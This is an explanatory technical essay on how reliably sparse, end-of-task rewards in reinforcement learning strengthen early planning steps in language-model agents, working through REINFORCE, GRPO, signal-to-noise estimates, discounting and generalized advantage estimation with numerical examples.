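# How reliably long-horizon reinforcement learning strengthens early planning when reward comes only at the end

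## What it means to reward an early thought

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve mathematical reasoning, programming and the work of agents, which are models that act over many turns with tools such as a web browser or a command line. On these tasks, the score often comes only once, at the end, after thousands of smaller decisions. Some of the most important decisions come early, such as which approach to try, what to check first and how to divide the work. Researchers have long asked how reliably a single final score strengthens these early decisions, and the question has become more pressing as tasks have grown longer.

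### One choice, many steps, one score

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. At step 1 it chooses between two plans. In plan A, it first writes a small test that reproduces the bug. In plan B, it starts by editing the file mentioned in the bug report. Either way, it then takes hundreds of steps, such as reading files, running commands, changing lines and making notes. At the end, an automatic check gives the agent a reward of 1 if the program works and 0 if it does not.

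The whole attempt, from the request to the check, is a *trajectory*. A *rollout* is a sampled trajectory, or a continuation sampled from a partial one. The agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. In a language model, the network is the policy, and a step can be as small as one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The single 1 or 0 is an *outcome reward*, which is sparse because no earlier step gets a score. The choice between A and B is a *planning step*, an early decision or stretch of written reasoning that sets the approach for what follows. The tokens that spell it out are *planning tokens*.

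Suppose plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 40%, and the agent currently picks each plan half the time. The *value* of a situation is the average future reward under the current policy. Here it is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after choosing A, and 0.4 after choosing B. The *advantage* of a step is how much it raises or lowers the value, so choosing plan A has an advantage of +0.1 and choosing plan B has an advantage of −0.1.

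Now suppose the agent chooses A, which raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, and two hundred steps later deletes a file that the program needs. The deletion lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.1, an advantage of −0.5. The check then fails, and the value falls from 0.1 to 0. The three changes add up to −0.5, the difference between the final reward of 0 and the starting value of 0.5. Ideal credit assignment would therefore give the choice of A a small positive credit and the deletion a large negative one. In a real task nobody knows these values, and the training algorithm has only the list of steps and the final reward of 0.

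Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described this difficulty in 1961 and called it the credit-assignment problem. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, and a learning machine has to divide the credit for that result among a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could simply receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this possible only if the parts being reinforced were sufficiently independent of one another, and he considered machines of that kind correspondingly weak at solving problems. As a cautionary example, he used Friedberg's program-writing machine, which generated random programs of 64 instructions and, after each success, made the individual instructions in the successful program more likely to recur. The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about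 a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky explained that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. For complex problems, he wanted a richer, more local definition of success, an early form of what researchers now call a *process reward*, a reward for an intermediate step.

### Right on average

Much of today's practice descends from a rule that makes no attempt to divide the credit. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named it REINFORCE. In its version for tasks with many steps and one reward at the end, the update after each trajectory is:

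change in weights = α × (r − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here r is the final reward and α is a learning rate. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to aₜ, the step it took in situation sₜ. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that step more probable. The sum runs over every step of the trajectory. The *baseline* b is subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. The difference, r − b, is the *credit*. Training multiplies the push towards each sampled step by the credit, so a negative credit pushes the policy away from that step. Methods that work this way are called *policy gradient* methods.

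The plan choice is simple enough to work through. Williams's simplest case is a unit that chooses between two options with a probability set by one adjustable weight. The push towards option A is then (r − b)(y − p), where p is the current probability of A, and y is 1 if the unit chose A and 0 if it chose B. With p and b both at 0.5, four things can happen:

| Plan and result | Share of trajectories | Push towards plan A |
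|---|---|---|
| A, success | 30% | +0.25 |
| A, failure | 20% | −0.25 |
| B, success | 20% | −0.25 |
| B, failure | 30% | +0.25 |

The average push is +0.05 towards the better plan. But two in five trajectories push towards the worse plan, because the agent either chose the better plan and failed later or chose the worse plan and succeeded anyway. No single trajectory contains enough information to show whether it is one of these cases.

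Williams explains that the rule works by measuring a correlation between variations in local behaviour and variations in overall performance. Luck and late mistakes affect trajectories under both plans, but over enough trajectories they average out, leaving the difference made by the plan. Averaging also handles steps that don't affect the outcome. In any one successful trajectory, a polite opening sentence receives as much credit as the plan, but if it appears equally often in successes and failures, its probability is raised and lowered equally. Williams proved that, when all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward.

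Setting the baseline to zero in the example leaves the average push at +0.05 but roughly doubles the variance of the push, because only successful trajectories then produce a push, and each push is twice as large. A baseline does not change the average push as long as it does not depend on the step receiving credit. The natural choice is the value of the situation, and a *critic* is a learned model that predicts this value from a partial trajectory.

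A rule that is right on average can still be unreliable, as Williams acknowledged. In theory, a learner using the simplest two-option version of the rule, without a baseline, eventually settles on one option for good. Its expected motion always favours the better option, but it always has some chance of settling on the worse one. Williams compared this to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers. In the running example, an unlucky early run could make plan A so rare that the agent stops trying it and gets no further evidence in its favour. Williams conjectured that more elaborate versions behave similarly and that the chance of settling on the worse option is typically "comfortably small". His evidence was simulation on small networks. He also reported that the many-step version was especially slow, which he attributed to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times.

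### The same number for every token

The uniform spread survives in a method now common for training language models to reason, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a critic alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically a model about as large as the policy, with the memory and computing costs to match. And since usually only the last token gets a reward, training a critic that is accurate at every token may be difficult. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The credit for rollout i is:

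Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of the rollout receives this number. Take a group of four equally long rollouts from the repair task, two under each plan:

| Rollout | Plan | What happens later | Reward | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | competent work | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | A | deletes a needed file | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | B | a lucky guess | 1 | +1 |
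| 4 | B | edits the wrong code | 0 | −1 |

In rollout 2, the choice of plan A, the slip that ruined it, and the two hundred competent steps in between all get −1. In rollout 3, plan B gets +1. The credits for the plan choice cancel across the group, so the agent learns nothing from this group about which plan is better. If the guess in rollout 3 had failed, the mean reward would have been 0.25, and the credits would have been +1.73 for rollout 1 and −0.58 for each of the others. Plan A would then have received more total credit than plan B, even though rollout 2 still counted against it.

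*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from REINFORCE and states as a theorem that every token in a rollout gets the same credit. The derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which rescales all the credits in a group by the same factor. If all the rollouts in a group score the same, none of them gets any credit, so prompts that the policy always solves or never solves contribute nothing.

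Their abstract ties the uniform credit to the outcome reward, which is only part of the cause. The outcome reward makes the total the same from every position, but the credit is uniform only because GRPO also subtracts the same baseline, the group mean, at every position. If an accurate critic supplied the baseline in rollout 2, the slip would receive 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and the steps after it −0.1. The plan would still receive 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, because its baseline is the value at the start. To give the plan its proper +0.1, training would have to take the credit from the change in the critic's estimate, from 0.5 to 0.6, and ignore the eventual result. Designers of these methods repeatedly have to choose how far to trust such estimates over observed results.

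Uniform credit is good enough to train capable systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes GRPO training with 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per update. The reward for each rollout combined answer correctness with adherence to a required format. During training, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that the updates improved whole attempts, but not whether they did so by strengthening good early plans, making later work less error-prone, or encouraging more checking, since any of these would raise the score.

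### Visible plans and hidden computation

"Early planning" in a language model can mean the text or actions the model samples early on, such as the sentence "I will reproduce the fault first" or the command that creates the test file. The update directly raises or lowers the probability of each of these steps. The term can also mean the computation inside the network that made such a sentence likely, for instance an internal representation of the fault that favoured testing before the model had written anything.

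Hidden computation of that kind has no term of its own in the REINFORCE sum. Williams (1992) covered this case by analysing networks whose output units are random and whose hidden units are deterministic. Randomness at the output is enough for exploration, and backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how each weight affects the output, assigns credit to the hidden units' weights. The resulting gradient estimate is again correct on average for every weight, but it is harder to determine which internal processes grow stronger as the weights change. Evidence that training makes written plans better or more frequent is therefore not yet evidence about the hidden computation behind them.

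### How long the trajectories are

*DeepSeekMath* capped its rollouts at 1,024 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* set the limit at 32,768 tokens and later raised it to 65,536, 64 times the *DeepSeekMath* cap. Typical lengths are lower. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts simple school mathematics at around 500 tokens and hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents commonly take 10 to 100 or more turns, each a model output and a response from the environment, and the total routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang regards uniform credit as a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories and becomes less informative as they lengthen.

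### A question that can be measured

Reliability can be measured by how often an update makes a useful early step more likely, and by how many trajectories the update must average over to do so nearly every time. In the repair example, with the baseline at 0.5, an update from a single trajectory makes the useful step more likely 60% of the time. Averaging over more trajectories raises that share.

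Both parts require a definition of a useful step. Zhang offers one that can be tested by experiment. The experimenter restores the situation just before the step, continues with either the actual step or an alternative, lets the same policy finish both attempts, and compares the average rewards. For an agent, this means restoring the environment as well as the text. Zhang gives a constructed case in which it is impossible to tell from the text, actions and rewards even whether a step helped or hurt, because the record omits a hidden state that influenced the outcome.

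The definition also makes usefulness depend on the current policy. Suppose the agent writes such poor tests that plan A succeeds only 30% of the time, while plan B succeeds 40% of the time. The average update will then weaken plan A, even if a more skilled agent would do far better with A than with B. This is the correct policy-gradient update because it is based on how well the current agent does with each plan. Training can therefore weaken a good plan because of unlucky sampling or because the agent carries it out poorly, and collecting more trajectories reduces only the first problem.

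## Theory: how noisy the credit for one early choice is

The average update favours the better plan, but a training run averages over a limited number of trajectories. The number needed depends mostly on the difference between the plans' success rates. Suppose plan A now succeeds 55% of the time and plan B 50%, and the agent still picks each plan half the time.

### Two plans five points apart

After N trajectories, half under each plan, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of

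√( 0.55 × 0.45 / (N/2) + 0.50 × 0.50 / (N/2) ) ≈ 1/√N

After 100 trajectories, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.10, twice the true gap of 0.05. The true gap equals two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real, only after about 1,600 trajectories.

The policy-gradient update makes much the same comparison. With the baseline at 0.525, the push towards plan A averages 0.0125 per trajectory, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), the average divided by the standard deviation, is therefore 0.05. Averaging over N trajectories multiplies it by √N, so the signal matches the noise after 400 trajectories and is twice the noise after 1,600. A normal approximation gives the chance that the average push points the wrong way:

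| Trajectories | Standard error of the gap | Chance of favouring plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 31% |
| 512 | 0.044 | 13% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 2% |

With eight trajectories, four under each plan, an exact count shows plan B ahead 31% of the time, plan A ahead 42% of the time, and a tie 27% of the time. The approximation splits the ties between the two plans.

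The 512 in the table is the number of rollouts in one DeepSeek-R1 update. All 512 give evidence about the same choice only if that choice comes up in every question and helps about equally in each. A general habit, such as reproducing a bug before editing the code, might come close. For a choice specific to one question, such as which lemma to use in proving a theorem, the relevant number is the 16 rollouts for that question.

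The number of trajectories needed to tell two plans apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between their success rates. The plans in the earlier example, which succeed 60% and 40% of the time, need about 100 trajectories for the gap to reach two standard errors, and plans one percentage point apart need about 40,000. Training can spread these trajectories over many small updates, but only while the policy keeps trying both plans and carries them out about as well as before.

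### The credit that belongs to other steps

Most of the noise in the push comes from steps other than the plan. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, write the credit for a whole rollout as a sum of contributions, one per token. If aₜ is the contribution of token t, the GRPO update for that token is

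aₜ ∇log πₜ + (sum of all the other contributions) × ∇log πₜ

The first term is the token's own signal. The second is *aliased credit*, which token t receives only because GRPO gives every token the total. In a long sequence, the total varies far more than any single aₜ, so the aliased credit dominates.

They assume such a decomposition exists and use it only for analysis. The changes in value in the repair example are one such decomposition. In the rollout with the deleted file, the plan's credit of −0.5 was the sum of its own +0.1 and −0.6 of aliased credit. The later changes average zero after either plan, because each is a departure from what the agent could expect at that point. Aliased credit therefore adds noise to the plan's credit without biasing it.

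When a token has no influence on the result, all its credit is aliased, but each update still changes its probability. Li and colleagues propose shrinking the credit on tokens that appear to have little effect on the answer. This reduces noise in the update as a whole, but it doesn't make the planning token's own credit more reliable, because reweighting that credit scales its signal and noise equally.

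The law of total variance shows how much of the noise each step is responsible for. It splits the variance of the final reward into the average variance within each plan and the variance between the plans' averages. In the 55% and 50% case this gives

0.249375 = 0.24875 + 0.000625

The choice of plan accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variance. Everything that happens afterwards accounts for the rest.

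Another researcher named Li applies the law repeatedly in an unrefereed theoretical note. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, first splits off the variance due to the current choice, then does the same for the next choice and so on to the end. If the environment is deterministic, as when a model only writes text, nothing else remains:

variance of the final reward = sum over all steps of the average squared advantage

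Most tokens add almost nothing to this sum, because the likely alternatives would have led to the same result. Li calls the situations that add a lot *critical forks*. The noise in the credit for a choice at one critical fork therefore comes mostly from the choices made at the others.

The formula also limits how many important choices a trajectory can contain. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, and a choice between two equally likely plans with advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 adds 0.01. A trajectory can therefore contain at most 25 such choices on average, whether it has 500 tokens or 500,000. A longer trajectory can contain more decisions, but they must then matter less on average.

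An agent's environment can also be random, as when a web page fails to load or a test passes only sometimes. Each such event adds another term to the sum. An unexpectedly bad result may then come from the agent's step or from chance in the environment, and Li points out that separating the two takes repeated rollouts of the same step from the same situation. The note leaves the resources this requires as an open problem.

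Earlier work on robotics-style control split the variance of the gradient in a similar way. *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) divides the variance of one step's term into parts from events before the step, the choice itself and what follows. The last two come to dominate as the policy becomes less random. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured comparable quantities and found that, in the task it plots, sampling only one continuation after each action added much more noise than sampling only one action. This agrees with the two-plan calculation.

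### A chain in which one mistake is fatal

Li uses a simple model to examine how this noise depends on the number of later choices. The agent faces a series of choices, each with a right and a wrong option. The final reward is 1 if every choice is right and 0 otherwise. Let p be the chance of choosing correctly at one step and P the chance of making every later choice correctly.

The value just before the step is pP, and after a right choice it is P. The advantage of the right choice is the difference, (1 − p)P. The observed reward after a right choice is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is √(P(1 − P)). Dividing one by the other gives the SNR of the credit in a single rollout:

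SNR = (1 − p) × √( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose p is 0.9 at every step and ten choices remain after this one, so that P is about 0.35. With an exact baseline of 0.31, a right choice followed by success gets a credit of +0.69, and a right choice followed by a later mistake gets −0.31. The average is only +0.035. It takes about 187 rollouts, all with the right choice at this step, before the standard error of the average credit is as small as the average itself. Other settings give the following counts:

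| Chance of a right choice at each step | 10 later choices | 50 later choices | 100 later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 187 | 19,300 | 3.8 million |
| 0.99 | 1,060 | 6,500 | 17,300 |

When the agent gets each choice right 90% of the time, the count grows exponentially, because P shrinks by a tenth with every added choice. At 99%, the count starts higher because each choice has almost no advantage left to detect, but it grows much more slowly because the later steps add less noise.

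In this model, a wrong choice leads to a result of 0, so with ten later choices its credit is always −0.31. The credit for a right choice is noisy because it depends on the later choices. It is +0.69 if they are all right and −0.31 if any of them is wrong. Every successful trajectory contains the right choice, but only about 15% of failed ones contain a mistake at this step, so a single failure is weak evidence that this choice was wrong.

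### The first choice and the last

Li's counts include only rollouts that have reached the step and chosen correctly there. An actual training run also includes trajectories that go wrong before the step, and the model also learns from wrong choices at the step. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) analyse the same kind of chain over all trajectories, using a constant baseline equal to the average success rate, which is close to what GRPO does.

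For any given step, let s be the chance of reaching it without a mistake, q the chance of getting it right and T the chance of getting everything afterwards right. The overall success rate is s × q × T. The average push on the step is proportional to s × T, because the choice makes a difference only if the agent reaches it and does the rest correctly. When success is rare, nearly all the variance comes from the few successful trajectories, and it is proportional to sT/q for a single trajectory. For an average over N trajectories, this gives

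SNR² ≈ N × (sT)² / (sT/q) = N × s × q × T = N × overall success rate

The step's position doesn't affect the result. Early steps have a high s and a low T, and late steps have the reverse, but only the product of s and T matters. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) derives the same exponential decline separately. In its derivation, the squared SNR of the summed update falls in proportion to pⁿ for n independent parts that each succeed with probability p.

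In a chain of 51 choices, each right 90% of the time, about one trajectory in 216 succeeds. By the exact version of the formula from Motwani and colleagues, the signal for the first choice matches the noise after about 222 trajectories, and the signal for the last choice after about 213. The numbers are close because both signals depend on the same few successes. Every trajectory includes the first choice, but later mistakes almost always ruin the result. Only one trajectory in 194 reaches the last choice without a mistake, but when one does, that choice alone decides whether it succeeds.

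For the same first choice, Li's formula gives 19,300 rollouts. This is the number needed to establish that the right choice does better than the agent's average. That average already consists mostly of right choices, so the margin is a tenth of P. The update in *H1* also uses the contrast with wrong choices, which always fail, so right choices beat them by the whole of P. A margin ten times larger needs roughly a hundredth as many rollouts. Every trajectory reaches the first choice, but the chance of reaching later steps is lower, and this accounts for the rest of the disagreement at those steps. In both formulas, the number of rollouts needed for the first choice grows as 1/P, so long chains still require many rollouts.

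Under this kind of training, being early is therefore not a disadvantage in itself, since GRPO's credit has the same variance at token 10 as at token 10,000. The first choice also has an advantage that the chain model leaves out. All rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the group mean is an appropriate baseline for the opening plan. By token 10,000 the rollouts are in different situations, and the group mean is a poor baseline for any of them. An accurate critic would remove this advantage by giving late steps a suitable baseline too.

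### What makes a plan hard to credit

Credit for an early choice is hard to estimate if the agent seldom tries the alternative. If the agent chooses plan A in only 1% of trajectories, with success rates still at 55% and 50%, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 40,000 trajectories instead of 1,600. The average push towards plan A is also 25 times smaller, and a group of 16 rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing plan A. Li shows that the difficulty remains even when the rare option always succeeds, the usual one always fails and the later steps add no noise. The SNR of a single trajectory is then about the square root of the rare option's probability, so an option tried once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred trajectories to reach an SNR of 1. Even a success raises the rare option's probability only slightly, and that increase has to persist in a policy that still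 strongly favours the usual choice. A model that opens nearly every task in the same way has this problem with every other opening.

An agent's ability to recover from a bad plan narrows the gap in success rate between good and bad plans, which makes the gap harder to detect. Suppose the good plan succeeds 80% of the time. If the bad plan succeeds 40% of the time, it takes about 20 trajectories for the gap to reach two standard errors. An agent that often notices the mistake and starts again might succeed 70% of the time under the bad plan, which raises the number to about 300. At 78%, it is about 6,600. The weaker credit is accurate, because the plan matters less to an agent that can recover. But the outcome reward doesn't penalize the wasted work, so as an agent gets better at repairing bad plans, it has less and less incentive to avoid them.

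A low overall success rate weakens the credit for every step. In the chain model, a fall from 10% to 1% requires ten times as many trajectories for the same SNR. Motwani and colleagues also show that, if the step size suits the noise, a noisy update is guaranteed at least a fraction SNR²/(1 + SNR²) of the improvement guaranteed for a noiseless one. At a success rate of 1%, about 100 trajectories are enough for half of that guaranteed improvement and about 900 for nine-tenths. The guaranteed improvement for a noiseless update also shrinks in proportion to the square of the success rate if other factors stay the same. GRPO divides the credits by the standard deviation of the rewards, which restores some of their lost size on hard tasks but enlarges the noise equally.

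Low success also limits how often a very good step can turn up. Li proves that the chance of sampling a step with an advantage of at least c is no more than the current success rate divided by c. If the agent has a 1% chance of success before a step, then at most 1 in 25 sampled steps can raise that chance by 25 percentage points or more. This is because the current success rate is an average over the steps the agent might sample, so it would already be higher if such steps were more common.

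### Longer trajectories and the noise of the whole update

Researchers often say that policy gradients become noisier as trajectories lengthen. The usual argument is about the whole update, which sums one term per step. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that if the final reward is only weakly correlated with any individual action, these terms are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum grows nearly linearly with the number of steps T.

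*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to language-model agents. It assumes that the return has little correlation with any single action, that the push directions at different turns are roughly uncorrelated, and that each turn contributes a similar amount of variance. For actions sampled from the current policy, the second assumption holds exactly before the reward is included, because the gradient of the log-probability averages zero at every step, whatever came before. It becomes an approximation once the reward multiplies every term.

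Zheng and colleagues use the result to argue for evolution strategies, which perturb all the network's weights at once, run the altered agent and shift the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. The perturbation is drawn once for the whole trajectory, so its variance contains no sum over turns. Longer tasks could still hurt the method by making rewards rarer. In their Sudoku experiments, it was competitive with reinforcement learning on puzzles needing at least 5 or 10 moves and beat the strongest GRPO run by 12.5 percentage points on those needing at least 15. They acknowledge that the longer puzzles were also harder in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of delay.

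Lin and Zhou (2019), in *Ranking Policy Gradient*, give a looser upper bound on the variance. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps and the square of the largest possible reward. It allows for the case in which the pushes from all the steps point in the same direction, so the variance may grow more slowly than the bound.

Under either result, the credit for the opening plan need not become noisier with length, because it varies only as much as the final reward, and the variance of a reward between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. Under the linear argument, going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the variance of the whole update by about 100. But if the success rates under the two plans stay at 55% and 50%, the credit for choosing between them is exactly as noisy as before, and 1,600 trajectories are still enough. Extra steps make the plan's credit less reliable if they bring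 the success rates closer together or push both towards zero.

That separation is complete only if each step has its own adjustable weights, which the derivation in *H1* assumes for the skills specific to each depth. In a language model, the same weights set the probability of the plan and of every later token, so a noisy update for token 9,000 can change the probability of the opening plan. The size of that change depends on how much the updates for the token and the plan overlap inside the network, which none of these derivations estimates. If developers lower the learning rate to keep a noisier total update stable, they also shrink the useful update towards the better plan.

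An experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that scarce reward is a more serious problem than gradient variance on short sequences. Models received a reward only for producing an entire sequence correctly. The experiment used a vocabulary of two tokens, eight rollouts per prompt, and sequence lengths from 7 to 10. GRPO and PPO made progress at the shorter lengths, but their performance fell steeply as length increased. If variance grew linearly with length, it would rise by only 43% between lengths 7 and 10. But a model guessing at random succeeds once in 128 attempts at length 7 and once in 1,024 at length 10, so the chance that a group of eight contains any success falls from 6% to 0.8%. The paper also attributes the decline to scarce signal rather than gradient variance. Stability still mattered. Without its penalty for drifting from a reference model, GRPO got 66.6%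 of sequences wrong at length 7 and learned nothing meaningful beyond length 8.

### Where the chain model departs from real tasks

The chain calculations with a fixed p assume that steps are independent, so the success rate on a long task is the product of the success rates on its parts. Motwani and colleagues tested this assumption with Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model, on school mathematics problems joined so that the answer to one became an input to the next. The model solved 82.79% of single problems. If steps were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains and 56.75% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.06% and 20.07%. For five-problem chains, independence would give about 39%, but the model solved 3.57%.

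The main result in *H1* holds under this test, because it uses the chance of getting each step right given that the earlier ones were right, and that chance can fall along the chain. But for chains of five, a forecast based on single-step accuracy would overstate the success rate elevenfold and understate the number of trajectories needed by about the same factor. Motwani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to skills that single problems do not exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They then trained on chains of gradually increasing length, which keeps the success rate high enough to learn from at each stage.

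The chain treats every mistake as fatal, so it underestimates how often agents succeed at long tasks. An agent that tests its work can make dozens of errors and still succeed, so its chance of success need not fall exponentially with the number of steps. But the ability to recover also narrows the gap in success rates between right and wrong choices, so each success is weaker evidence about the plan than the chain implies.

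Credit for an early choice is less noisy when only one route leads to success. Consider a chain in which the first choice is right half the time and the later steps then succeed 80% of the time. Overall success is 40%, and a single trajectory is enough for the signal to match the noise, because success never follows the wrong choice. With two plans that succeed 55% and 50% of the time, overall success is higher, at 52.5%, but matching signal to noise takes 400 trajectories. Both plans succeed almost equally often, so a success is only weak evidence for the plan that preceded it. Raising the overall success rate therefore doesn't guarantee better credit for planning when many routes lead to the goal.

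In all of these models, a plan is also a single recognisable choice between options. In a language model, the plan may take fifty tokens to write, and the next rollout may express the same plan in different words. If each wording had to be learned separately, the evidence would be divided among them, and each would be tried only rarely. Shared weights can pool that evidence, because an update that makes one wording more likely also raises the probability of others that the network represents similarly. Weight sharing lets noise from later tokens reach the plan, but it may also reduce the number of trajectories needed to learn the plan. The derivations do not show which effect is larger.

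## Theory: what discounting and length weighting do to early steps

The calculations so far gave every step the full final reward. Training methods can shrink an early step's share of that reward in three ways. A *discount factor* reduces a reward for each step of delay. A setting called *lambda* reduces how much of the credit comes from later results, and the critic supplies the rest. *Length weighting* divides a rollout's update by its number of tokens, so each token of a long rollout counts for less.

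### The discount factor

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. Training multiplies a reward by γ once for every step between the action and the reward, so a reward R that arrives k steps later counts as γᵏR.

| Delay in steps | Weight with γ = 0.99 | Weight with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.000045 |

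The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the *effective horizon*. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. A reward at that distance keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward ten times further away keeps less than 0.005%.

Discounting can make credit less noisy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats γ purely as a way to reduce this noise in tasks where the goal is the undiscounted total reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward at each of 1,000 steps, each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an action affects only the next reward. The undiscounted total has a standard deviation of about 32. With γ = 0.99, this falls to about 7, while the effect of the action stays the same. When Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated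 two-legged robot to walk, with a reward every hundredth of a second, γ between 0.99 and 0.995 worked best, which gives an effective horizon of one to two seconds in episodes of up to 20 seconds.

Discounting doesn't provide this benefit when the only reward comes at the end. If all trajectories have the same length, discounting multiplies the signal and the noise in a step's credit by the same factor, so the SNR for the opening plan doesn't change. The plan's update only becomes smaller relative to the updates for later steps. With γ = 0.99, a step 1,000 steps before the end gets about 1/23,000 of the last step's weight.

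This shrinkage occurs because the usual update leaves out a factor of γᵗ from the credit at step t. The exact gradient for reward discounted from the start of the task includes that factor, which gives every step of a trajectory the same total discount.

### Plans that pay off slowly

When trajectories differ in length, discounting can also change which plan training favours. In the repair example, plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 40%. Suppose plan A takes 300 steps because the agent writes a test first, while plan B takes 200.

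| γ | Discounted value of plan A | Discounted value of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

When γ is below about 0.996, the average update favours plan B. More trajectories cannot correct this, because the error is in the average itself. Schulman and colleagues point out that a discount below 1 biases the update however accurate the critic is.

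The same preference for speed can help early planning when the better plan is also faster. The agent that recovers from bad plans succeeds 80% of the time after a good plan and 78% after a bad one, and without discounting, that gap took about 6,600 trajectories to detect. If the good plan takes 200 steps and the bad plan, with its repairs, takes 400, a γ of 0.999 widens the gap in value from 0.02 to 0.13, which about 85 trajectories are enough to detect.

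In *GEM* (2025), a small language model had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ led to fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 turns that only binary search (halving the remaining range with each guess) can achieve. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), smaller values of γ shortened a model's answers to school mathematics problems, but values that were too small could reduce accuracy.

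### OpenAI Five's longer horizon

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game whose matches last about 45 minutes. The system took one step every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 per game. OpenAI raised its horizon from 60 seconds of game time to 840 during training. The paper calculates the horizon as 0.133 seconds divided by 1 − γ. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the γ for the longer horizon as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. For an opening move in a full-length game, the change raised the weight on the final result from about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 0.04.

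To test the effect, the team took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons raised the win rate against the original agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest tried (6 to 12 minutes). Berner and colleagues concluded that training could assign credit accurately over these periods. Win rates are indirect evidence for this, because they do not show which decisions improved. The agent also received rewards during the game, for example for collecting resources, so its training did not depend only on the final result.

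The longest horizon was not necessary for this level of skill. A second agent, Rerun, was trained from scratch with the final version of the game and training system. Its horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Although the horizon was 840 seconds, the system trained on pieces of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play. No piece contained both the opening and the result of a long game, so credit for the result could reach the opening moves only through the critic.

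### Lambda and the critic

Both OpenAI Five and many language-model systems calculate credit with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed. It starts from the surprise at each step, written δ:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and V(sₜ) is the critic's estimate of the value just before that step. The credit for step t is then a weighted sum of this surprise and all later ones:

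credit = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 1 and one final reward, each temporal-difference (TD) error before the last is the change in the critic's estimate from one step to the next. If λ is 0, a step's credit is its own TD error. If λ is 1, its credit is the sum of the TD errors from that step onward, which equals the final reward minus V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

In the repair rollout with the deleted file, plan A immediately gets its +0.1 credit if the critic is accurate and λ = 0.95. The deletion two hundred steps later reduces that credit by only about 0.00002, because 0.95²⁰⁰ is so small. With λ = 1, the plan gets −0.5, as before. If the critic is accurate, a low λ gives early steps better credit because it removes the noise from later steps.

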